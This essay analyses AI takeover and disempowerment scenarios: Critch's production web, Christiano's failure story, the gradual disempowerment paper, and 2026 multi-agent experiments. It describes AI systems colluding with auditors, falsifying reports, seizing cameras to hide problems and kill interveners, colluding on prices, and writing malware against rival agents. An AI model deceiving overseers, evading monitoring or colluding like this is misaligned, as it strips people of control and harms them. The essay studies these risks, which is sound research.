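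The last version is about decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), which run on software rules instead of having directors. A fictional company releases free bargaining software to promote its currency. Five of these DAOs exist by day 30 and dozens by day 60, and by day 150 they have deals with almost every major company. They build houses and feed much of humanity for free, and give some homeowners cars and yachts to keep them from calling for regulation. In the second year, three DAOs start covering the Earth with factories that build factories. Each takes about six hours to assemble and produces five more a day until its materials run out. With unlimited materials, one factory would become about 60 million in ten days.

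This version fits poorly with the others because it is much closer to an AI takeover by several AI systems than to a series of ordinary business decisions. The DAOs plant news stories through anonymous sites, and armed drones visit some national leaders to pressure them to give up their nuclear weapons.

### Why correcting one company might not help

Critch uses the comparison to introduce what he calls a robust agent-agnostic process, which tends to continue whichever participants carry out its steps. His example is a group of friends walking to a restaurant. The walk is robust because if one friend gets distracted, the rest keep going and the straggler catches up. It is agent-agnostic because different people can lead at different times and the group still arrives. Critch points out that if you want to keep one friend away from the restaurant, it can be easier to persuade the whole group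 to go somewhere else.

Critch thinks a robust process usually has a control loop behind it, a mechanism that pushes a system back when something disturbs it. A thermostat, for example, turns on the heating when an open window cools the room. In the production web, the loop is competitive pressure, which rewards faster production and eliminates slower production, including production by humans.

Suppose five construction companies use automated management. After a scandal, one of them brings back human managers to check every large contract, so its bids are 10 percent higher and arrive two weeks later. Clients take their business to the other four, and the careful company either shrinks or drops the checks. Soon the industry is as automated as before, although nobody at the other four did anything wrong. Critch concludes that aligning or shutting down a particular system or company won't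 be enough, and might even be harder than changing the structure they all operate in.

A rule that made all five companies check their contracts would remove the penalty for doing so. But in the version with the adapting banks, the same loop operates among countries, so a national rule might just move the construction business abroad.

Critch offers two explanations of the extinction, which he regards as compatible. One is that many agents contributed to it without any one being mainly responsible. The other is that competitive pressure gradually deprived people of control and then drove them extinct. He wants to address the first by giving every agent a strong preference against marginalising humans, and the second by reducing the pressure and finding more cooperative ways for companies to deal with each other. He admits that nobody has worked out what level of pressure would be tolerable.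 He also says that some of these processes are good, and endorses a proposal for market-like competition to supply regulation that could keep pace with AI.

The stories are a useful way to think about automation, but four stories by one writer can't establish that the process is robust. They vary the order in which jobs disappear, who runs the banks and how fast it all happens. But shareholders never successfully tell their companies to change course in any of them, and no government seizes the power stations while it still can. The comparison therefore makes it plausible that the order of automation doesn't matter much, but leaves open whether people would lose control at all.

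The loop may also be weak. A reviewer on the forum where Critch's post appeared objected that in almost all the scenarios, a large part of the economy always makes the most efficient change available. Real companies can stay inefficient for a long time if they are big enough, and customers sometimes punish changes they dislike. If the careful construction company's bids were 0.1 percent higher instead of 10 percent, it could probably carry on for decades. The reviewer expected that more work on the scenarios could address most of these objections, and still thought the post was among the most important on the subject.

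### Managers and software in 2026

The closest real counterpart to the management assistant is probably at Block, the payments company behind Square and Cash App. In February 2026 its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, laid off about 4,000 people, nearly half the staff, citing AI. He predicted that most companies would make similar cuts within a year (Angelo 2026, *Block CEO Jack Dorsey lays off nearly half of his staff*). Block's shares rose more than 20 percent before the market opened (Kurtenbach 2026, *Jack Dorsey lays off 40% of Block*). In Critch's story companies automate because they are losing business to competitors, but Block's investors rewarded the cuts before any competitor had time to respond.

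*From Hierarchy to Intelligence* (Dorsey and Botha, 2026) describes how AI would replace managers at Block. Block's staff work remotely, so most of what they do leaves a record. AI would use these records to keep an up-to-date picture of the whole company and share it with everyone, which was much of a manager's job. Another system would assemble financial products for particular customers, such as a loan for a restaurant about to run short of cash, without a product manager deciding to offer it. The company would have no permanent middle management, but people would still make ethical decisions and those where a mistake could be disastrous. Dorsey and Botha say that Block is at an early stage and that parts of the plan will probably break.

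By November, Block was selling its internal AI tools to other companies through a platform called Builderlab, according to 商傳媒's *金融科技巨頭單季毛利衝 32 億美元 多西推企業 AI 搶市* (2026). This resembles the stage at which management software spreads from company to company, although Block is still a long way from operating without people. Third-quarter gross profit was $3.2 billion, up 22 percent on a year earlier, while spending on product development fell 11 percent. Gross profit is revenue minus direct costs, so it doesn't measure what the layoffs saved, but customers clearly didn't leave. About 65 percent of gross profit came from Cash App, and Shaju and Srivastava (2026), in *Block raises full-year profit outlook as Cash App drives Q3 growth*, credit steady consumer spending for part of the improvement.

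Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, cut about 20 percent of its workforce while reporting record revenue. *AI agents are flattening corporate hierarchies* (Goldman, 2026) quotes its chief executive, Matthew Prince, as saying that the vast majority of those laid off were "measurers", meaning middle managers and people in finance, legal work, internal auditing and revenue recognition. He kept the engineers. Critch's story also has AI replacing managers first, though many people had expected engineers to go first because AI writes code well. The loss of internal auditors seems more relevant to the story than digital currencies do, because auditors are among the people best placed to notice when a company's automated decisions stop making sense.

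In a Korn Ferry survey of 15,000 professionals that Goldman cites, about 41 percent said their companies had trimmed management layers in the previous year. Goldman describes the trend as far from mainstream, with the largest changes at technologically advanced companies. InternetUA's *Компанії масово скорочують керівників через ШІ* (2026) adds that companies also cut managers to save money and make decisions faster, so the figure shouldn't count as a measure of automation.

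Factories have changed less. *Agent Manufacturing* (2026) reports that a Siemens system at PepsiCo, in which AI agents propose changes and simulations test them, raised throughput by 20 percent and cut capital spending by 10 to 15 percent. It also warns that choices that make sense for each agent can combine badly, and that people may struggle to follow decisions that pass through several agents. Both are early forms of problems in Critch's story. But the system made the PepsiCo plant more efficient without giving it the ability to make almost any product or to build another plant.

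### Robots with legal rights

Critch later described a different route to a similar ending in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), written with the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman. The paper sorts scenarios in which AI leads to the death of all or almost all humans by whether anyone intends to kill. In its unintentional scenario, language models handle much business correspondence by 2026, and humanoid robots become common from 2027. People befriend the robots and begin to argue about whether the robots are slaves. More and more jurisdictions give certain robots rights on a par with those of humans, and some ban people from owning sufficiently intelligent ones.

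In 2030, unionised robots join the workforce as legal persons. They pledge their earnings to charity and pay small dividends to their creators. They soon become the main producers and consumers in the world economy, and humans become a minority of both customers and voters. Stock markets come to reflect industries in which robots serve robots. In one region after another, land earns less as farmland than it would with solar panels and other machine infrastructure on it. Food runs short, and most of the remaining humans die of starvation or other side effects of the machine economy within a few years. Some humans turn to violence and the robots kill them "as pests", which seems to conflict with the scenario's premise that nobody has the goal of killing humans.

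The mechanism differs from the production web's mainly in how people lose control. The web's companies still have human shareholders and boards, who can't work out what the companies are doing or make them stop. In many places, Critch and Tsimerman's robots have no owners because legislators freed them. They don't need opaque accounts or secret objectives, since they can earn, spend and vote openly. Demand closure occurs because the robots are themselves customers, and national statistics might well count their purchases as consumption.

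One of the protections in Korinek's model is that machines have no property rights, and in this scenario the law removes it. Refusing to let robots own property or vote would therefore block the scenario, at least in countries that kept refusing. That refusal would do little to stop a production web, because companies can already own land and sign contracts.

In another of Critch and Tsimerman's scenarios, people stay firmly in control of a self-sustaining loop. By 2029, privately owned robots do enough mining and manufacturing to keep producing more robots, and the companies that own them no longer depend on the rest of the economy. Their executives drift into armed conflict with governments, and one company releases a bioweapon after secretly developing a vaccine for its own staff. A government can't make such a company comply by cutting off its supplies or customers, so it has few options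 except force.

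## Would firms that obey their owners still produce this outcome?

In the production web, companies that people set up to serve their owners end up serving nobody. In the comments under Critch's 2021 post, Paul Christiano and Carl Shulman argued with him about whether this could happen if every AI system did what its owner wanted (intent alignment). Critch's view implies that everyone might still die even if companies solved intent alignment, whereas Christiano and Shulman's view implies that solving it would more or less prevent the production web.

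### Where an obedient company would spend its money

Christiano agreed that a company whose software faithfully served its shareholders would also automate, trade with other automated companies, and reinvest heavily while returns were high. But eventually somebody decides what to do with the proceeds, and he couldn't see at what point such a company would use them against its shareholders' interests. Competitive pressure to produce efficiently doesn't force companies to keep the output from their owners.

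He made a similar point about the end of the story, when people run out of food and oxygen while the machines still get electricity and new factories. Companies that can organise all that could presumably organise a food supply too, if their owners wanted one. He also asked why an aligned chief executive wouldn't explain to its worried board where things were heading.

Another commenter's partial answer was that companies maximise the value of their shares, not the welfare of their shareholders. Suppose a thousand people own a factory, and dumping its waste in their river would add $1 million to profits but do them $3 million of harm. Management software told to maximise profit will dump the waste. The owners lose $2 million overall, so they have good reason to change the instructions, and obedient software would let them. It's much easier to see why obedient companies would keep harming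 outsiders, who can't change the instructions, than why they would keep harming their owners.

### Aligned enough to keep running

Critch replied that Christiano was treating alignment as all-or-nothing, whereas Critch meant a matter of degree. Researchers will make systems more aligned without making them perfect, and small imperfections can compound, as in Alexander's hundred layers of companies. Critch's example was 0.9999 to the millionth power, which is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. This calculation only applies if the errors multiply and nobody corrects them, so the outcome depends heavily on whether owners keep checking.

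In Critch's version, the firms stop obeying their owners. At first the automated chief executive meets regularly with the board, whose corrections keep it on course. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells it to act without meeting first. The chief executive warns that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less well, but the board tells it to go ahead. Each board wishes the others would stop doing this, but they never reach a deal, and Critch pointed to antitrust law as one obstacle. The web of companies as a whole is then misaligned with humanity, but each part is aligned well enough with the people who deal with it that they let it keep running.

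Christiano thought such a system was misaligned. In his view, keeping an owner happy with each decision while drifting further from what she really wants is a central example of what alignment research tries to prevent. Another participant suggested that the two men disagreed about how hard the check-ins are. If one team can do a check-in in a couple of days, the system was probably only slightly misaligned to begin with. If a check-in takes a large part of the effort that went into training the system, Christiano's description fits better.

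Critch also reasonably asked whether his critics had inferred misalignment from particular decisions or only from the bad ending. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, warns that if people count every harmful outcome as misalignment, they can use the word to explain any failure and nobody can test the explanation. He would judge a system against a target fixed in advance. Christiano applied roughly this kind of test to a story of his own. Under his test, a machine is misaligned if it takes actions that it can easily tell its operators don't want. Critch's chief executive seems to pass when it skips the meetings, because it gave a warning and followed an order. It would fail if the board later asked for the profits and it kept reinvesting them.

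Obedient software can still leave every owner worse off. Suppose two rival companies each earn their owners 10 if both keep the check-ins and 6 if both drop them. If only one drops them, it earns 12 and the other earns 4. A faithful chief executive will advise dropping the check-ins whatever the rival does, because 12 is more than 10 and 6 is more than 4. If both companies follow that advice, each earns 6 instead of the 10 it would have earned had both kept the check-ins.

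Critch is therefore right that aligning each company with its owners doesn't guarantee a result the owners like. But each board would gain 4 from a binding deal, and its software would identify that gain. Several commenters asked why aligned systems wouldn't broker such deals themselves, or work out better ways to bargain once people asked them to. Earning 6 instead of 10 is also much less serious than extinction, which would require the boards to carry on after honest advisers had told them they were heading for it.

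### Do the machines cooperate better than their owners?

Critch answered that the parts of a society that maximise production might be better at cooperating than the society itself. He imagined two cultures that both want to preserve human values. In one, a subculture starts to put efficiency ahead of those values, so gradually that no leader sees a need for talks. The subculture's automated companies give its culture an advantage, and the other culture copies them. The efficient subcultures on both sides cooperate easily because they share a simple aim, while the cultures around them have complicated aims that conflict.

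Part of this came from Wei Dai, another writer on AI risk, who had suggested that groups with unified values might outcompete groups with mixed values by coordinating better.

Christiano asked how, for example, US and Chinese widget industries would help each other make widgets, and why competition would reward them for it. They wouldn't share their methods for free, because a US company that gave its methods to Chinese rivals would do worse than one that sold them. The US would also want the company to sell them. Christiano noted that the companies in the production web compete with each other for profit, so a monopoly supplier among them would charge the others whatever price earned it the most.

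Critch suggested that two monopolies might agree to charge each other less if both benefited. That is realistic, and fast automated negotiators may well find more such deals than people do. But the owners of both monopolies would benefit too, so the monopolies would be cooperating on their owners' behalf. Critch then said he would try to sort out the confusions in a new post, and this part of the exchange ended without an example of production units cooperating at their owners' expense. The lack of an example is probably the weakest point in his case, because he relied on this kind of cooperation to explain why the efficient subcultures win.

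### What it costs to spend money on people

Companies that reinvest everything might win simply because they grow faster than companies that spend part of their income on people. Christiano thought this effect was real but very slow. He estimated that if the average saver saves 99 percent and you save only 95 percent, your share of the world falls by about half by the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold.

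He didn't give a formula, and there are at least two ways to do the calculation. Growing 10,000-fold takes about 13.3 doublings. If you keep 95/99 as much as the average saver at each doubling, your share falls to (95/99)^13.3, or about 0.58 of what it was. If growth rates are instead proportional to saving, your wealth grows about 6,900-fold (10,000^(95/99)), and your share falls to 0.69 of what it was. Either way, you keep more than half of your influence and become thousands of times richer, so competition from people who save slightly more poses little threat.

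The result depends heavily on the 95 percent. Christiano himself put the global savings rate at about 25 percent. If people keep saving 25 percent while automated companies save everything, the proportional formula makes people 10,000^0.25, or ten, times richer, while the companies become 10,000 times richer. People then have 0.1 percent of their former share. (The once-per-doubling formula would leave them with a ten-thousandth of their original wealth, because it treats people as consuming three quarters of everything they own at each doubling, not three quarters of their income.)

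But people wouldn't have to save so little forever. Suppose they save 25 percent of their income at first, then hold their consumption at its original level as their income grows. In effect, three quarters of their wealth permanently pays for consumption, and the remaining quarter grows as fast as the companies' wealth.

| How much people save | How much others save | Growth in people's wealth | Share left, relative to the start |
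|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 99% | 6,900-fold | 69% |
| 25% | 100% | 10-fold | 0.1% |
| 25% at first, then more as consumption stays fixed | 100% | 2,500-fold | 25% |

The table uses the proportional formula and assumes that people live on income from capital, so it doesn't cover anyone who owns no capital. In the second row, people are much better off by today's standards but have almost no economic influence. They could even go hungry if the price of farmland rose in line with the companies' wealth, because they could then afford only a thousandth as much land as before. This is Korinek's worry about machines outbidding people. The third row suggests that a period of restraint would prevent most of this, as long as the companies still hand over the money when people decide to spend it.

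Taxes would also affect the outcome. Christiano pointed out that governments typically transfer far more from high savers to low savers than the gap between savings rates of 95 and 99 percent. Suppose the two groups start with equal wealth, and the government taxes the high savers' income and gives the proceeds to the low savers. A tax of about 2 percent would keep their shares of wealth constant. If people saved 25 percent and companies saved 100 percent, the tax would have to be 60 percent. For every $100 that each group earns, the companies would keep $40 and save all of it, while people would have $160 and save a quarter of it, which is also $40.

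A 2 percent tax would be easy to collect, but a 60 percent tax would give companies a strong reason to move. Christiano guessed that Critch had low-tax countries in mind. He thought these countries would gain ground even more slowly than high savers do, and that people have typically lost property to war much faster than that.

Critch agreed that supporting people costs very little in the long run, but he worried that ruthless organisations might overtake the rest in the early years, before anyone reacted. Differences in savings rates alone can't produce that, because they take many doublings to matter. His argument therefore needs some other early advantage. The main candidate he offered was cooperation, but he had no clear example of it.

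### Governments with honest advisers

Shulman thought governments would react. In 2021 he put the economies of the US, its NATO allies and Japan at over $40 trillion and China's at over $14 trillion, out of a world economy of more than $130 trillion. He considered AI and computing even more concentrated in these countries. Their governments already regulate companies and invade small countries for reasons much less serious than human extinction.

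If intent alignment works well enough that a government's AI doesn't blatantly lie to it, the AI will warn its leaders that unregulated AI havens will kill them. Shulman argued that the leading powers are few enough to strike a bargain, and rich enough to bear a large cost and still stay ahead of smaller countries. He compared their motives to those for avoiding nuclear war rather than those behind climate policy. The argument would be weaker if AI let tiny companies or countries match the superpowers before anyone could stop them.

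The small number of powers matters a lot. If a thousand similar companies are ruining the environment and one stops, it prevents about a thousandth of the damage and may go out of business. If one of two blocs stops, it prevents half the damage, and it can make all its companies stop at once, which no company's board can do.

Critch asked whether Shulman was claiming that American and Chinese culture wouldn't race to the bottom in giving up human control. As of 2021, Critch saw at least a 10 percent chance this century that two or more cultures would gradually give up control of their technology until humanity accidentally went extinct. He saw at most about a 3 percent chance that a single system would take over the world. About three years earlier, he would have given much higher figures for both.

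Shulman agreed that the US and China might wreck the world by knowingly taking enormous risks, even with aligned advisers, although he thought they probably wouldn't. He found it really hard to believe that competition among company boards would wreck the world without an extreme failure of alignment. He also said that aligning individual systems reasonably well seemed to remove well over half of the risk.

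Another commenter offered as a counterexample a hypothetical war in which leaders let AI systems make military decisions, wrongly believing them to be very competent. The systems recommend hair-trigger threats in good faith, and the two sides' threats set each other off. Shulman doubted that leaders would delegate so completely and irreversibly to systems that were so bad at forecasting. The example shows that aligned systems could cause a catastrophe through poor judgement. But a production web takes years to build, which gives its advisers many more chances to notice a mistake.

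### A story in which every machine is misaligned

Christiano's *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021) describes an economy a lot like the production web. Machines run factories, design other machines and decide what to finance, and most automated factories make parts for other automated factories. People can't follow any of this, so they judge the machines by results, such as whether their investments rise and their cities look safe.

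Early on, the automated systems cheat. A financial adviser puts a client's money into a Ponzi scheme, a factory colludes with its auditors to report fake revenue, and drones in a war game let the enemy take a city while making it look as though all is well. People respond sensibly by training the systems to avoid anything that humans will later recognise as fraud, and by adding more cameras and audits.

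This works for years, and people live well. But the machines are learning to prevent anyone from reporting a problem, which isn't the same as preventing problems. Eventually they seize the cameras and data centres, permanently replace the incoming data with good news, and stop or kill the people who try to intervene.

Christiano says that every machine in the production web story is misaligned. Each looks for plans that people will judge to be good in hindsight, whether or not those plans give people what they want. In his view, the outcome doesn't come from machines that try to help but fail because of how they interact. He believes intent alignment would be enough to prevent the production web, though not every danger from AI.

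Christiano doesn't offer the story as a forecast. In it, alignment is somewhat harder, society more competent and the outcome worse than he expects. Much depends on whether people have 30 years to respond or only three. In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, a recorded talk, he still considers it most likely that trouble would come in a world where very few humans understand the most important domains.

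A shareholder might be unable to tell the two stories apart for a long time, because in both her account balance rises and she has no idea what the company does. She would learn more by withdrawing a large sum and spending it on real goods, though in Christiano's story the machines would let her do so for as long as refusing would cause a complaint. Critch and Christiano also differed on remedies. Critch wanted more researchers to work on bargaining among companies and countries, because he expected tech companies to work hard on alignment anyway. Christiano doubted that commercial pressure would be enough, since customers might be fairly happy with badly misaligned systems that please the board and pass every audit.

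### Experiments with groups of agents

Researchers have since asked whether aligned agents can do harm together. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) argues that an agent can match its specification perfectly and still take part in harmful collective behaviour, and *The Coming Crisis of Multi-Agent Misalignment* (2025) warns that interactions between agents can amplify misalignment. Großmann argues that alignment "does not compose", meaning that a system made of aligned parts may not itself be aligned. Christiano would ask whether the individual agents were perfectly aligned to begin with, and Großmann concedes that none of the studies he cites on this point established that they were.

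*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of agents on the same tasks. Ten tasks asked for a business proposal, based on cases in which US regulators penalised companies. The other two asked for software, such as a system that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis on a limited budget. With Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, teams did better on business goals but followed Claude's published ethical principles less closely. On a seven-point ethics scale for the proposals, single agents scored 2.9 points higher than teams, or 2.3 points higher excluding cases in which an agent refused the task.

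Agents with narrow jobs, such as making financial projections, tended to ignore ethics. When a colleague emailed them a concern, they sometimes ignored it and stopped writing to that colleague. This is a small, real example of the drift Alexander feared.

The gap seen in teams varies by model and task. With the newer Opus 4.5, it fell from 0.48 to 0.05 (on a scale from 0 to 1) for the proposals and almost vanished for the sepsis task, but it didn't shrink at all for a news recommendation system. Shen and colleagues found no general gap in OpenAI's GPT models. The client gets a more profitable proposal, while the people harmed are patients with untreated sepsis or readers who see more false news. So the experiment supports the claim that obedient companies can harm outsiders, but not the claim that they would act against their owners.

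Agents working for their owners can also collude on prices. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), three to eight agents sold goods with identical wholesale costs, each trying to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When they had no direct channel, they used a public listings board to match each other's prices to the penny. The agents cooperated readily, as Critch feared production units would, but they did so for their owners and at customers' expense.

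In another experiment, agents had to get their jobs through a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They flooded it with requests. In one run it received 2.4 million and accepted 117 jobs. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) studies a similar problem, in which agents draw on a shared energy reserve. Each withdrawal meets one agent's current needs, but together the withdrawals can empty the reserve and leave the whole group with worse service later. These cases are closer to Critch's boards, since every agent pursues its own task and all of them lose. A limit on requests or withdrawals would probably fix both problems, if somebody has the authority to set one.

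Anthropic also told three agents to rewrite the same software, each in a different programming language, without telling them about each other. They locked each other out and wrote malware to kill each other's programs. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled, while 98 percent of runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce. This is some evidence for Christiano's side, because it suggests that better systems can learn to bargain. But Mythos-class models often locked the others out before making peace, and it would be worrying if companies that control power stations did the same.

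### Owners who would accept it

Critch later gave a different answer to Christiano's question. In *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (2024), he expects between 1 and 10 percent of people to tolerate an economy that leaves no room for humans, and to gain power by doing so until they die too. He calls their attitude "successionism", the acceptance that machines will replace humanity within our lifetimes. Some people hold it because they dislike humanity, and others because they think of AI as our children or care only about their own goals. He believes, based on his impression from talking to hundreds of colleagues rather than a survey, that more than 1 percent of AI developers feel this way, and perhaps as many as 10 percent.

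A version of the story in which firms obey their owners avoids Christiano's objection, because the AI does exactly what its owners want and everyone else suffers. It also loses the original story's most striking feature, that nobody wanted the ending.

By 2024, Critch had become far more pessimistic, putting the chance of extinction from AI at about 85 percent. He attributed 35 percentage points of this to losing control of one of the first AGI systems, and 50 to people gradually ceding the economy to machines afterwards. He placed 40 of those 50 points between 2030 and 2040, although a clarifying comment gives the figure as 44. According to the comment, if everyone is dead by 2035, loss of control is a more likely cause than owners who accepted the outcome.

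Successionists could increase their share of capital by reinvesting everything while others consume, as the mathematics charity did in the steel and robot example. If they start with 5 percent of all capital and everyone else saves 25 percent, then under the proportional formula they would own half once their wealth had grown about 50-fold. If everyone else saved 95 percent, successionists would still own less than 8 percent after their wealth had grown 10,000-fold.

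Shulman's argument applies here too. The other 90 to 99 percent of people would have governments, armies and honest AI advisers, and for a long time they would also own most of the capital. Critch wants them to use that time to build up industries such as healthcare, farming and education, which serve people rather than machines, so that large companies have a commercial interest in keeping humans alive.

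## How people lose influence as workers and customers: the gradual disempowerment paper

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that companies already have the kind of commercial interest in people that Critch wants to create, and that AI will gradually remove it.

"Gradual Disempowerment" argues that economies serve people partly because workers and customers pressure them to. Workers strike or refuse to join a company they dislike, and customers boycott a brand or pay extra for free-range eggs. A car company also needs workers who are fed, trained and able to get to work, and customers who can afford a car, so it benefits from a prosperous society even if nobody at the company cares about people. David Duvenaud, a University of Toronto computer scientist who co-wrote the paper, told Rob Wiblin in a 2025 podcast interview that "life can only get so bad when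 you're needed".

If machines do the work, companies lose this reason to look after people. Strikes no longer hurt them, and boycotts hurt only companies that still sell to households. Unlike the argument about the production web, this one doesn't depend on companies having strange objectives.

### What the American figures measure

Kulveit and colleagues cite US figures that put household consumption at about 70 percent of GDP and labour's share at about 60 percent. These add up to more than 100 percent because GDP can be measured as total spending or as total income, and consumption is a share of spending while labour's share is a share of income.

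The consumption figure shows that firms selling finished goods can't ignore households, but it doesn't measure how much households influence the economy, since GDP leaves out intermediate inputs and counts a purchase the same whether a person or a shopping agent chose it. The figure could also fall for harmless reasons, such as a few years of heavy investment in factories that will later serve people.

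The labour figure shows how much income people would lose if wages disappeared, but it is a poor measure of their bargaining power. A port's crane operators might account for 1 percent of the cost of shipping a container, yet the port stops if they walk out. Call-centre staff might account for most of a company's costs but be replaceable within a month.

The two figures are more informative together. If labour's share fell to 20 percent while consumption stayed at 70 percent, people would be living on dividends and government payments, and firms would still need them as customers. If both fell and stayed low, people would probably be losing influence as workers and as customers.

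Some evidence suggests that labour's share of income has started to fall. Growiec and colleagues cite a 2025 finding that AI development systematically lowers it across European regions. But Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, see no big effect on employment so far, only leaner start-ups, flatter hierarchies and steady or rising demand for experienced managers. Both can be true, because profits can grow faster than wages without anyone losing a job.

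### Why firms would buy from machines

Kulveit and colleagues name four forces that would push firms to replace people.

Competitive pressure works as it does in the production web. If a bakery chain asks two mills to quote a price for flour, and the automated mill answers within a second with a price 3 percent lower, the other mill has to automate or lose the account.

AI is also easy to copy. When an accounting firm staffed by people wins a hospital group as a client, it needs more accountants, who take years to train. An automated firm runs more copies of its software and pays only for the computing.

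Gaps in regulation let firms automate before anyone has decided whether they should. A power company might have to pay an inspection company for a licensed engineer to sign each turbine inspection, while no rule covers monitoring software. It can cut inspections to the legal minimum and buy the rest of its monitoring from an automated firm. By the time regulators write rules for the software, the inspection company may have laid off most of its engineers.

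Falling investment in human skills can do damage before AI can do the job well. For example, an engineering firm that designs hulls for a shipyard might expect AI to take over the work within eight years, and so stop training graduates. If its senior engineers retire after six years, the shipyard must buy designs from an automated firm, even if they are worse or more expensive than the old ones. This is probably the hardest of the four to reverse, because training a senior engineer takes years.

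These forces explain fairly well why people would lose jobs and control over decisions. They explain much less well why people would lose influence as customers, since a mill without staff still sells flour that people eat. People would lose that influence mainly by losing their wages, so this part of the argument depends on whether they have other income.

### How gradual would it be?

*Organizing Intelligence* shows why cheap AI copies might not replace human firms straight away. In its worked example, a coder scores 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and a writer scores 1 at coding and 9 at writing. Because weak skills hold a firm back, either worker alone has a productivity of only 1.8, while a balanced team has a productivity of 5. An AI system that scored 4 at both skills would be more productive than either worker alone but less productive than the team.

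Firms also need their members to coordinate. Imas and colleagues give each worker a coordination score, *c*, and in their example output per worker is highest at a firm size of 1.75/(1 − *c*) − 1. Human specialists score 0.75, so the best size is six people. At a score of 0.9 the best size is 16 or 17, and at 0.97 it is about 57. Above 1 there is no best size, because a bigger firm always produces more per worker. AI agents are still poor at coordinating. The paper cites a 2025 study in which teams of AI agents failed on 41 to 87 percent of tasks. It also cites OpenAI researchers who say that agents tend to end up working independently instead of dividing the labour.

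If agents became good enough at coordination, firms run entirely by AI could suddenly outcompete human ones, whereas AI replaces people gradually inside mixed firms. The sudden shift might also leave less trade to observe, because the steel company and the robot company could merge, making their exchange of steel for robots an internal transfer.

Growiec and colleagues give a different reason to doubt that the decline would be steady. As long as people must do some of the essential tasks, their work is the bottleneck, and in the long run labour keeps a substantial share of income. That share goes to zero only if AI can do every essential task. Labour's share could therefore stay substantial for years while AI improves enormously, and then collapse.

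Pascual Restrepo's *We Won't be Missed* suggests that labour's share of income might take a while to fall even once AI can do all the essential work. From then on, that share can't exceed the human share of total computing power, counting brains. Restrepo puts all the world's computers at 10²¹ operations per second and one brain at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸. Even at the low end, eight billion brains have about 80,000 times the computing power of the machines, so the ceiling wouldn't fall to half until machine computing had grown 80,000-fold. But this assumes that copying a person's work takes as much computing as the person's brain does. If it takes a thousandth as much, the ceiling would fall to half after only 80-fold growth.

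A stable labour share would be weak evidence that nothing is wrong. This matters because Tom Davidson, a researcher and critic of the paper, argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people can wait to deal with much of the problem until it appears, since it would develop slowly and visibly.

### From less influence to too little food

Relative disempowerment means that people lose their share of economic influence but remain well off, while absolute disempowerment means that they can no longer meet their basic needs. Duvenaud expects the relative kind to look rather good at first, with cheap goods, excellent services and perhaps a long period in which nobody has much reason to take anything away from humans. Problems begin once the economy has doubled enough times to make land or energy scarce.

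Suppose a field feeds a group of families. They can pay up to $6,000 a year for it, and their income grows by 5 percent a year. A data-centre firm wants to put solar panels on the field. It would pay up to $2,000 a year, and that limit grows by 20 percent a year.

| Year | Most the families can pay | Most the data-centre firm will pay |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $6,000 | $2,000 |
| 5 | $7,660 | $4,980 |
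| 8 | $8,860 | $8,600 |
| 9 | $9,310 | $10,320 |

The families lose the field in year 9, although their income has risen by 55 percent. Until then, they can win it at auction by paying slightly more than the firm would, so their rent rises from about a third of what they can afford at the start to nearly all of it by year 8. Materials such as copper or fertiliser could become unaffordable in the same way.

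The outcome also depends on who buys the computing. The data-centre firm can keep raising its bid while these families grow poorer if it sells to automated firms that buy more computing every year, but not if it sells mostly to people like them. Demand closure therefore makes absolute disempowerment much easier, although a few very rich human customers would have a similar effect. If the families own the field, however, the rising price makes them rich.

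Models differ on whether wages alone would protect people. In Restrepo's model, average wages end up higher than before AGI while labour's share of GDP goes to zero, so people are disempowered in relative but not absolute terms. But he assumes that computing grows without limit. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports an estimate by Matthew Barnett, who has written on the economics of AI, of a roughly 33 percent chance that wages fall below subsistence within 20 years and a 67 percent chance that they do within a century. The reasoning is that AI workers could multiply faster than factories and other physical resources, leaving too much labour for the resources available.

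### People who own capital

Davidson accepts that human wages will disappear but does not accept that humanity will become poor. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. If AI systems do earn wages, these may fall until they just cover the systems' upkeep, as in Korinek's model, leaving the systems nothing to save. AI advisers can also invest people's money for them.

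This needs people's capital to grow about as fast as everyone else's. In *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, Scott Alexander summarises the usual argument that it will, because everybody will have about equally good AI advisers and so earn the same return. People's returns are not equal now. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel (2025) point to the economist Thomas Piketty's finding that American universities with larger endowments earned higher returns between 1980 and 2010, because large funds can hire better managers and access more kinds of investment.

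People need access to investments as well as advice about them. A commenter who answered Davidson on Kulveit's behalf pointed out that most people in the US and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI at the time. Another replied that the same rules would keep most AI systems out too, so the rules would concentrate wealth among well-connected humans instead of transferring it to machines. That seems right, but everyone else would still be left out. Growiec and colleagues give a US Gini coefficient of 0.75 for wealth and over 0.9 for publicly traded shares, where 0 means that everyone owns the same amount and 1 means that one person owns everything. Davidson himself expects an extreme concentration of power among humans.

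Some of Davidson's readers also doubted that AI systems would have nothing left to save. Companies in competitive markets sometimes earn more than their costs and reinvest the difference, and AI systems could do the same. One reader suggested that AI systems could blur the line between their own consumption and business expenses. Davidson called this an interesting problem that would exist even if nobody paid AI systems wages. The problem is serious because the steel and robot companies grow without AI systems appearing to have any savings.

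The reply also assumes that legal ownership keeps giving people real control. In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024), Beren Millidge doubts that humans could live off a competitive AI economy by default, even if they owned all the capital at the start. Kulveit gave the example of the British tax authority, which still collects revenue in the king's name, though the king no longer decides how to spend it. Another reader objected that English kings lost their powers through rebellion and a beheading, which looks more like a violent AI takeover than a gradual loss of power.

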